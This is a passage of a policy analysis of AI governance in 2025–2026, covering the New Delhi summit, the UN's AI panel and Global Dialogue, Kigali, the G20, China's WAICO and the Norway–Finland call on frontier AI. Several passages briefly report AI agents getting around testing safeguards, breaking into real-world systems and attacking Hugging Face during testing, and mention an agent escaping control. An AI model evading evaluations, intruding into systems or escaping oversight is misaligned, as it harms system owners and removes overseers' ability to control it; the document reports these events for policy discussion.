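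Campaigners had worried before the summit about how much influence they would have. In January, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) described each summit as a tussle between the ambitions of the host and those of the AI industry. DFRLab later criticised the lack of strong representation from civil society and workers' organisations in New Delhi. Research ICT Africa took part in the summit but also worked with partner groups outside the main venue. It wanted more attention to harms already common in Africa, such as hate campaigns, discrimination and the use of AI to undermine elections, none of which appears in the declaration.

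Governments at the summit talked a great deal about AI sovereignty. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity" when a government builds critical infrastructure on a company's closed system that it cannot audit. The declaration calls for "respecting national sovereignty" but does not mention a government's right to audit what it buys. A campaign group that had the draft in January could have proposed a sentence on that right.

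Seeing the draft earlier would not have been enough, though. France's long consultation had not satisfied critics of the Paris statement either. Campaigners don't sign these statements, so they can't bargain by withholding a signature and need a government to propose and defend their wording. That government has to use goodwill it could have used to get its own wording accepted. Some signatories in New Delhi, such as China, Russia and Iran, would hardly have welcomed a paragraph on human rights.

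### What India's hosting achieved

The South Centre views the summit favourably, arguing that it showed how the concerns of developing countries "can be placed at the heart of the global AI agenda". The headings support this. The signatories at Bletchley gave developing countries one sentence, while in New Delhi access to AI resources came first and most of the other pillars were about skills, science and useful applications. India chose those pillars, and a host that had frontier companies and feared losing control of their products would probably have chosen others.

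But the summits had been moving this way since Seoul, when rich countries were the hosts. Developing countries and the companies that sell AI also both want it to be used more widely, and the American government announced new programmes at the summit for exporting American technology. An appeal for wider adoption therefore met little resistance. Requests that would have cost the richer countries money were less successful. At the summit, António Guterres called for a global AI fund of $3 billion for developing countries, but the declaration doesn't mention the fund or any sum of money.

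Most of the investment pledged at the summit was for India, the host. Research ICT Africa puts the total pledged at $250 billion. According to DGA Group, two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion for infrastructure in India. The summit probably made a real difference to India's AI industry, but it's hard to see what Mozambique and Nepal, which also signed, gained from those pledges.

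A less favourable view is that India got wide support by asking for very little. Research ICT Africa credits the declaration with "wider buy-in from a more representative group" but calls its governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It also regrets that New Delhi produced no new coalition of governments, whereas Seoul had led to the network of safety institutes and Paris to a coalition on AI's environmental effects whose 91 partners included eleven governments. DFRLab is less critical of this, because none of the earlier summits was designed to produce binding standards either.

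The large number of signatories probably doesn't fully explain why the text was weak. The wording was already weak on 10 February, when the list of endorsers was blank, and it stayed the same while the count went from 70 to 91, so India did not give up a sentence to win over the last twenty governments. India may have written a harmless text from the start because it wanted a long list, but the known changes look more like concessions to a few powerful participants. Fiji, for example, is unlikely to have objected to the word "inclusive" and had no power to remove it.

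The Paris statement was also weak on frontier risk, but it included the word "inclusive" and references to human rights, gender equality and the UN's work on AI, and the United States refused to sign it. The United States did sign India's text, which had none of these. So India probably made its concessions to win Washington's support, rather than that of the 39 developing countries. If so, inviting fewer developing countries would not have made the declaration stronger.

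### Hosting and shared drafting

A developing country that hosts a summit writes the first draft of the statement, and it may think of things that Britain or France would not. But this does not give other developing countries a part in the drafting. The working groups may have let some of them help draft the charters and frameworks. There is no public evidence of shared drafting of the declaration, although the negotiations could have been more open than the surviving documents show.

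India also doesn't represent most of the others well. It has a large software industry, companies that want to build frontier models, and digital public services it wants other countries to copy. The Global AI Impact Commons suits a country with successful projects to show, since DGA Group says the early examples came from "India and beyond". Fiji is more likely to use the platform to find other countries' projects than to show its own. That may well be useful to Fiji, but nobody has shown that Fiji asked for it.

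The declaration's only reference to natural resources shows how the interests can differ. Signatories recognise AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and conclude that AI systems should be more efficient, which is the view of a country that has to pay for those inputs. A Congolese drafter would probably have added a line on minerals, which an Indian drafter had no particular reason to include.

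Even India's advantage lasted only one summit. Switzerland will write the host draft for 2027, and the New Delhi declaration does not give India or any other signatory the right to see it early.

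## The United Nations route, where every country may take part

In 2025 the UN General Assembly negotiated a resolution on AI governance among all 193 member states. Fiji and the Gambia, which may have had no say in the wording of India's declaration, could propose changes to this text. The negotiation lasted more than seven months, and the resolution created a scientific panel and an annual meeting but set no rules for AI.

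### Twenty-one months from a promise to a meeting

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers non-military digital technology. In it, governments decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the size, membership and powers of both for later talks.

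| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the Compact | 22 September 2024 | |
| First consultation on the panel and the Dialogue | 17 January 2025 | 3.8 |
| First full draft of the resolution | 19 March 2025 | 2.0 |
| Assembly adopts the resolution | 26 August 2025 | 5.3 |
| Assembly appoints the panel | 12 February 2026 | 5.6 |
| Dialogue opens in Geneva | 6 July 2026 | 4.7 |

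The whole sequence took 21.4 months. The resolution took 160 days from first full draft to adoption, ten times as long as the Bletchley Declaration took from its draft of 16 October to publication. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, since the resolution had to settle how two institutions would work and the Bletchley text created none.

### How 193 governments edit one text

At the UN, co-facilitators rather than a host government write the first draft, and they do so on behalf of the whole membership. In November 2024 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica as co-facilitators (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025).

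They held two rounds of consultations with governments and one with companies, researchers and campaigners, then issued an "elements paper" summarising the points raised. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) states that these points are not necessarily proposals for wording. The zero draft, as UN diplomats call a first full text, followed less than three weeks later.

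Delegations then went through the draft in meetings called readings, and the co-facilitators issued a new version when they thought they could narrow the differences. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists dates for five readings of the zero draft, three of the first revision and a consultation on the second. Including the three consultations before the zero draft, there were twelve meetings with governments between 17 January and 11 June.

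The final stage was more hurried. On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent all missions a fourth revision under the silence procedure, with a deadline of 1 p.m. the next day. That gave them less time than the official in Marenza had, and much less than the 72 hours in the Assembly's pandemic rules. But these delegations had already worked through several versions and had to check only the changes, while she was seeing her text for the first time. At least one delegation seems to have objected, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August and the text the Assembly adopted differs from the fourth in several places.

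### What the G77 won and lost

A mission with three diplomats can't attend twelve meetings on AI and also follow everything else at the UN. Most developing countries therefore negotiate through the G77, which has more than 130 members and usually speaks jointly with China. The group works out a common position, and one delegation argues for it. In 2025, Iraq read out the G77's statements and Kenya negotiated for the group. The four governments that asked most clearly in 2026 to help write the rules all belong to it.

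The table compares the group's public demands with the adopted resolution. The left column draws on the group's statements of 19 February, 14 March and 26 August 2025, and the right column on the resolution itself, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| What the G77 asked for | What the Assembly adopted |
|---|---|
| Strong provisions on capacity building | A detailed clause in the Dialogue's agenda, and a paragraph on the work of UN agencies |
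| Participation in nominating the panel | "due consideration to nominations from Member States" |
| Government representatives as the panel's plenary | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| A Dialogue that stays in one place | Sessions alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Policy recommendations or shared frameworks from the Dialogue | A summary by the co-chairs of each session |

Capacity building is the best-documented gain. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, covered this topic on the Dialogue's agenda in two words, "capacity gaps". The third revision, issued on 24 June, replaced them with a clause about bridging AI divides, access to AI applications, and "high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries". The drafts don't show who proposed the new wording,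 but the Group of 77 (2025) had pressed for capacity building since February and called it "first and foremost" among its priorities when the Assembly adopted the resolution.

Like India's charter, the clause does not oblige anyone to provide computers. The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and left it to voluntary donors to pay for travel by delegates from developing countries.

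The G77 lost the argument over the panel's composition. It wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with governments in the plenary and independent scientists in the working groups. In March it argued for a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". The EU's priority was the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, and the final text is much closer to the EU's position. The secretary-general recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.

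The wording on nominations shows why access to a late draft can matter. The second and third revisions called for due consideration of candidates nominated by member states. The United Nations dropped this phrase from the fourth revision, which was under the silence procedure, but it returned in the adopted text. Governments would have lost it if the text had closed on 18 July.

### The shrinking outcome

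Governments also argued about what all this talking should lead to, and here each version after June promised less than the one before:

- In the third revision, they would negotiate a General Assembly resolution on AI governance.
- In the fourth, it had become a declaration reflecting "common understandings", open to endorsement by companies and other non-state groups as well.
- In the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas".

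*UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital diplomacy, calls the planned resolution a contentious point in the talks but does not name the governments that opposed it. The G77 wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and got a vague one, but it still joined the consensus.

The change also put off the negotiation. On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs for 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Any common understandings from it will go into a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that begins that September, three years after governments adopted the Compact.

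### The panel's first report

More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The South Centre reports that the Assembly appointed the secretary-general's candidates by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. All member states could vote, but 72 of them, more than a third, did not.

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026, elected Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and presented a preliminary report in Geneva four months later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of its findings. The panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per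 cent. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.

Much like the G77, the panel attributed the gap between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to the technology. It made no policy recommendations. The resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments are to follow.

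### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the first Dialogue, by the UN's count. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170. The UN's figure is the most reliable because the UN organised the meeting, and it is far higher than the 118 or so countries that went to New Delhi. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said many states were "eager to finally have a say", according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

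Six months of consultations produced over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first among the topics, while most other groups put safety first. A summit text that reflected the average government's priorities would therefore probably give more space to skills and computing power than to loss of control, whoever drafted it.

The governments in Geneva did not negotiate a text. The resolution provides instead for a summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

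- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not only access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

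None of the four deals specifically with frontier AI, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" had its own session.

A summary avoided the problems of negotiating a text. Two days would have been far too short for 163 delegations to settle disputed wording. The United States, which sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and economic growth, did not have to decide whether to sign anything, and China and the EU did not have to agree on what human rights require of an AI system. But delegations could not amend the summary, and they can't cite it as wording that other governments agreed to.

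At a discussion that Brookings held later that month, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

### Demands from campaigners in developing countries

Anyone could send in a submission, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that states keep control of the agenda and the negotiation even in forums open to others. In April 2026 a group of campaigning organisations sent the co-chairs a letter about their own role in the process (Derechos Digitales, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

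In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an end to "AI extractivism", meaning an industry that relies on cheap labour, minerals, energy and water from developing countries. They asked governments to hold companies accountable throughout the AI supply chain, write data rules that are fair between countries, and invest in public computing power for the world. They also wanted to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from climate agreements, under which every country has duties but richer countries have larger ones.

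After the Dialogue, both coalitions joined three others in a report, in which they called for the co-chairs' summary to include outright prohibitions. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists these as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas of convergence contain no prohibitions. The proposed ban on AI that uses lethal force was unlikely to be included because the resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military AI.

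### Too slow, too weak, or too much work?

If the panel's estimate is right, the tasks AI agents can handle doubled three to five times between the Compact and the Geneva meeting, making them 8 to 40 times as large. Defenders of the UN can reply that drafting took up only a quarter of that period. The first consultation came almost four months in, and choosing the panel took more than five months, but those delays need not recur. Once the panel existed, it reported in under five months. This is a good reply for rules meant to last a decade, but not for an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the Geneva session, and the Dialogue does not meet again until the following May.

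Critics of universal drafting also expect it to produce only weak wording that every government can accept. The retreat from a resolution to common understandings supports their view. But other parts of the text became stronger as more governments worked on it. In the second revision the Assembly only "encourages" panel candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and from the third revision on it "requires" them to. The limit on panel members from one country was also added late. Governments seem to have accepted firm wording about how the panel works but resisted it on what they themselves would have to negotiate. The New Delhi declaration, whose drafting India led, was no firmer about obligations.

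American opposition is a more serious difficulty, since Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" in September 2026. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, so the United States cannot veto a text there as it can in the Security Council. In August 2025 it did not try to stop the AI resolution, which passed by consensus. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it. It probably accepted the AI resolution only because the text required so little. A majority could adopt stricter rules without American support, but a statement on testing frontier models won't achieve much if the country with three quarters of the largest computers ignores it.

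The burden on small missions remains, and they usually ease it by working through the G77. A delegation can save effort by endorsing a group's statement. When the Assembly questioned the panel's co-chairs in June 2026, the Emirati speaker endorsed the statements of the G77 and the Arab League and added a few points from her own country (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026).

A drawback of pooling is that the bloc's members must first agree among themselves. In March 2025, five days before the zero draft came out, the G77 was still debating how to word its position on the panel's secretariat and had not decided how many Dialogues it wanted or where to hold them. Members that buy cobalt would have to agree to a Congolese request about the metal before the group could present it to anyone else. The DR Congo could still raise the matter on its own if it had a diplomat free to attend the meeting.

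## Statements drafted outside the summit series in Kigali, at the G20 in Johannesburg and in China's forums

Developing countries have also worked on AI texts outside the summit series and the UN. African governments signed their own declaration in Kigali in April 2025. That November, South Africa got the G20 to adopt a text with a section on AI while the United States stayed away. In July 2026, China gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found an international organisation for AI. If countries turn to other forums because they are excluded from drafting in one, the lists of countries that joined these three efforts should reflect that.

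### Fifty-two African countries in Kigali

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April 2025, two months after the Paris summit. The NUS Centre for International Law's *CIL Newsletter April 2025* (2025) reports that the summit's declaration had 54 signatories: 52 African countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on digital policy. Three African countries had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and seven had signed in Paris.

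AI Expo Africa's copy of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all of Africa's 54 UN members as signatories except Tanzania and the DR Congo. The DR Congo's absence is surprising because a year later it was among the four countries that asked most clearly for a part in writing the rules. The list doesn't show whether the Congolese government objected to the text or had nobody there to sign.

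More than 50 countries contributed to the declaration, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025). Smart Africa, the technology company Qhala, and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution "facilitated" it, which could mean anything from organising meetings to writing the first draft. It is unclear how long the work took or which governments changed the wording, so officials in Togo or Lesotho may have had no more say in this text than in the Paris statement.

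The Kigali signatories use much firmer verbs than those in New Delhi, who mostly "take note". They write "we shall" ten times. They promise computing centres in every region of the continent, open African datasets and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and they endorse an African scientific panel and an Africa AI Council. They also name a sum of $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund, from public, private and philanthropic sources. The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts do not name a sum.

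But they don't say who will pay into the fund or when, and the text sets no deadlines or reporting requirements. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* calls the declaration bold and comprehensive, but also "very, very fluffy in parts".

### South Africa's turn at the G20

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The task force's meeting in Cape Town on 30 September produced only a chair's statement. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) calls for AI governance that "facilitates the meaningful participation of developing countries". The leaders' declaration two months later needed the agreement of other governments, and in it the G20 (2025) recognised only "the need to incorporate the voices of developed and developing countries".

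The declaration has four paragraphs on AI. The leaders reaffirm the G20's 2019 AI principles, support a role for the UN alongside other forums, and list issues that governments must address, including safety, human rights, bias and "appropriate human oversight". They note a UNESCO facility that helps countries write AI policies. They also welcome an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform between the G20 and the African Union.

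The Atlantic Council's opinion piece *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* calls India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia "co-authors" of the G20's digital agenda. It cites no drafts or negotiating positions, and two phrases it attributes to the declaration, "human-centered" and "development-oriented", are not in the AI section. The claim is still plausible because these four countries held the presidency one after another from 2022 to 2025, and the AI section refers back to the declarations that G20 leaders adopted under India and Brazil. South Africa could therefore start from wording that two other developing countries had already got the whole group to accept.

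More countries than usual could also follow the G20's work as guests. South Africa invited 16 guest countries and six others representing regional blocs, according to IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity, equality, sustainability for inclusive growth* (2025), although the members had once agreed on a limit of five guests.

The leaders adopted the declaration on the summit's first day. PTI's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025) reported that those attending adopted it by consensus, despite American attempts to stop it. allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) adds that Argentina opposed the text. If both reports are right, South Africa treated the text as agreed with the United States absent and Argentina opposed. It could do so because the declaration didn't oblige either country to do anything.

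South Africa's presidency also shows that a different drafter can add different subjects. The Johannesburg text has four paragraphs on critical minerals, while India's declaration of February 2026 mentions natural resources only as something AI uses up. In the Johannesburg paragraphs, which don't mention AI, the leaders welcome a voluntary framework that aims to "promote local beneficiation at source", meaning that countries should process their ore before exporting it. Ten months later South Africa's foreign minister was still asking for more processing in Africa.

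### An organisation proposed by China

Xi Jinping proposed China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It was a national proposal that other countries could welcome but had not negotiated. China and Zambia also lead an informal group at the UN on building AI capacity. China's most ambitious project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

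China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and held the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, meant to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though Guterres attended the ceremony.

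The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Another eight signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and a Chinese spokesman said China was still working to get it running, according to Xinhua.

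On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify the organisation's founding treaty, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). What members will decide is less clear, because the foreign ministry's announcement covers the organisation's purposes and seat but not how members vote or whether they can adopt standards.

It is also unclear how far the other founders negotiated the agreement. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said that China had pushed to create the organisation together with like-minded countries, according to 吳 (2026), in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. Reuters reported that no country had formally announced its membership before the day of the signing. The other governments may have negotiated quietly for months, or they may have received a Chinese text and decided whether to accept it. The eight that signed two weeks later could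 no longer change the text, whatever part they had played before.

China offers developing countries training as well as a seat. In Shanghai, Xi announced 5,000 places for them on training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Divided equally among the more than 130 members of the G77, that is fewer than 40 places each, but even five would help a ministry with one AI official.

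In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that developing countries need "seats at the table" less than they need the means to evaluate models, regulate what they buy and get computing power. They write that it is easy to get such countries onto a list of signatories. This argument suits China, which has training and technology to offer. It is also a reason not to treat 38 signatures as a measure of WAICO's success.

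### Do countries left out of one room go to another?

China used the exclusion of developing countries to recruit members for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan for it in 2025, he warned of an AI "monopoly" before an audience that included many delegates from developing countries, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Pakistan best fits this appeal. It signed none of the summit statements from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, and its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, went to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

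Most of the other evidence suggests the opposite. Chinese announcements and press reports name at least 21 of the 38 founders, and at least seven of those had already signed a summit statement: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia. Indonesia signed at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in Paris, and it belongs to the G20, so it had hardly been shut out of other forums when it joined this one. Barbados, South Africa and the DR Congo are not among the 21, though any of them could be among the remaining 17.

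The Kigali declaration doesn't support the claim either. Rwanda, the host, had been at Bletchley Park, and all seven African countries that signed in Paris also signed in Kigali. The declaration cites the "foundational outcomes" of the first three summits, which a protest against them would be unlikely to do. At least four of its signatories (Cameroon, Ethiopia, Sudan and Togo) later joined WAICO. In Johannesburg, the G20's most powerful member chose to stay away, and the others went ahead without it.

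China's own exclusion doesn't explain much either. It launched its initiative before it was left out of the small session at Bletchley Park, and proposed WAICO a few months after signing in Paris. American limits on the chips China can buy, which date from 2022 and have since tightened, explain Li's talk of monopoly at least as well.

A weaker version of the claim is that governments join a second forum to improve their position in the first. Marenza, the invented country, could tell the next summit host that it will sign only if it gets the draft a month ahead, and mention that Shanghai has just offered it fifty training places. No such exchange is known in any of the three cases, but diplomats would rarely have one in public. Dar came closest when he praised WAICO at the Security Council while asking for open forums under the UN. He made no threat, and anyone already willing to let Pakistan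 in would have taken his remarks as praise for an ally rather than as pressure.

There is better evidence that countries use one forum to prepare for another. South Africa and the African Union both signed in Kigali, and both are members of the G20. Several of Kigali's subjects turned up in the Johannesburg declaration seven months later:

| Subject | Kigali, April 2025 | Johannesburg, November 2025 |
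|---|---|---|
| Computing power | "We shall ensure" computing infrastructure in all regions | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Skills | "We shall develop a pipeline of AI practitioners" | "AI talent and training" as a building block |
| Data | A framework for open African datasets | "high quality and representative datasets" |
| Control | "sovereign compute infrastructure" | "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" |
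| Money | A fund of $60 billion | "voluntary contributions" |

The AI section of the G20 text doesn't cite the Kigali declaration, and both may have drawn on the African Union's existing AI strategy. Either way, African governments had a common list before they negotiated with richer ones, and they got most of its headings into the text. The text left out the money they had promised themselves in Kigali, where they hadn't needed Germany and Japan to agree.

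Cai and Guan also expect this kind of cooperation on particular subjects. They think developing countries are too different from one another to form a "third pole" in AI governance soon, but could coordinate on affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

### Why these texts have so little on frontier risk

The Kigali declaration mentions risks three times, always in general terms: alongside opportunities in the preamble, as a subject for public education, and as a research topic for the African scientific panel. It contains nothing on catastrophic harm, loss of control or biological weapons. The AI section of the G20 statement from Johannesburg refers to safety and human oversight, but it also has nothing specific to frontier systems. Xi, whose country builds frontier models, did call in Shanghai for greater awareness of risks and for keeping AI under human control.

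Most African governments have no company that develops frontier models to supervise. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6 per cent of the American total. A sentence on testing frontier models before release would have required no action at home from the signatories in Kigali. The summit's theme was jobs, and President Paul Kagame said there that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player" (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*).

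Some politicians also think that rules should come later. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said in Shanghai (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He wanted countries to be able to seize the opportunities of AI first. The drafters in Kigali may instead have left frontier risk to the summits they cited. That would have been a mistake, since governments in Paris had just dropped most of the subject. A rich country hosted that summit, so developing countries are not the only ones to neglect frontier risk.

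The omission could still hurt the countries that made it, since they may one day need a prompt warning that an AI agent has escaped in another country. Both texts predate the incidents of July 2026, which made this danger much easier to imagine. If African governments set up the scientific panel they endorsed, its mandate to study risks is broad enough to cover this one.

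## Small groups acting fast in the calls of September and November 2026

The incidents of July 2026 led to two new statements on frontier risk. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, about a week after they thought of it, and twenty countries backed it that day. France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which AI companies signed alongside governments. Six countries were on its first list of signatories. The United States and China did not sign either statement.

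### From a dinner in Rovaniemi to New York

In September the heads of several AI companies publicly warned about the pace of their industry's work. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said that if three heads of arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. He was already in touch with colleagues abroad about a political response, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

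The idea of a joint text came up at about that time, at a dinner with European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, planned as a discussion of the Arctic. Støre and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, agreed to lead the effort. They wanted as many names as possible for the UN's high-level week, so they spent a hectic week making phone calls, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026).

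The drafting record is not public. Norway and Finland presumably wrote the first version, but it is unclear when Kenya or Singapore received it, or whether any of the other governments changed the wording. The whole process took a week, so a government called on the Friday can hardly have done more than suggest a phrase and answer yes or no.

The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on one page. The leaders note that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They then make three requests:

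- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

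The middle request includes something many developing countries had asked for, and its verb, "ensure", is firmer than any wording on the subject in the New Delhi declaration. The leaders also want to manage the risks without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. But they do not name a sum or a provider. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency or compulsory testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

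It is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, because only governments can impose it. A rule requiring tests before release also would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out while OpenAI was testing them. Shared incident reports could at least have warned others sooner.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He would not say whether the new institution should belong to the UN or be organised regionally.

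### The September signatories

The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen, who is also among the 22, signed as president of the European Commission. The countries were:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
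- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Five of these countries were classed as developing under the World Bank classifications in force at the time of the New Delhi summit: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. They make up a quarter of the list, a smaller share than at Bletchley Park, in Paris in 2025 or in New Delhi. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch.

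Four governments asked most clearly that month for a part in writing the rules. South Africa signed, but Barbados, the DR Congo and Pakistan did not. South Africa's foreign minister still told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, so his president's signature had evidently not met the country's demand for a role.

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France was missing too, but cautioned that not signing was different from opposing the principle. India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom hadn't signed either. A day later France had still not signed, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), which suggested that France might rather initiate a text than sign someone else's. This was reasonable, since Støre had mentioned that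 the G7, under French leadership, was working on ideas for the next step. It is unclear whether France joined later.

### Praise from the UN, doubts in Berlin

António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, in nearly the same words as the 22 leaders (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). He also welcomed a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI safety and loss of human control. The UN was slow to produce agreements among governments, but its experts had covered the same subject by then.

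Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he had signed because the risks cross borders, and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). When an interviewer on Norwegian radio asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change, he more or less conceded the point and said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

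AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thought the signatories had misunderstood the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said society was losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison.

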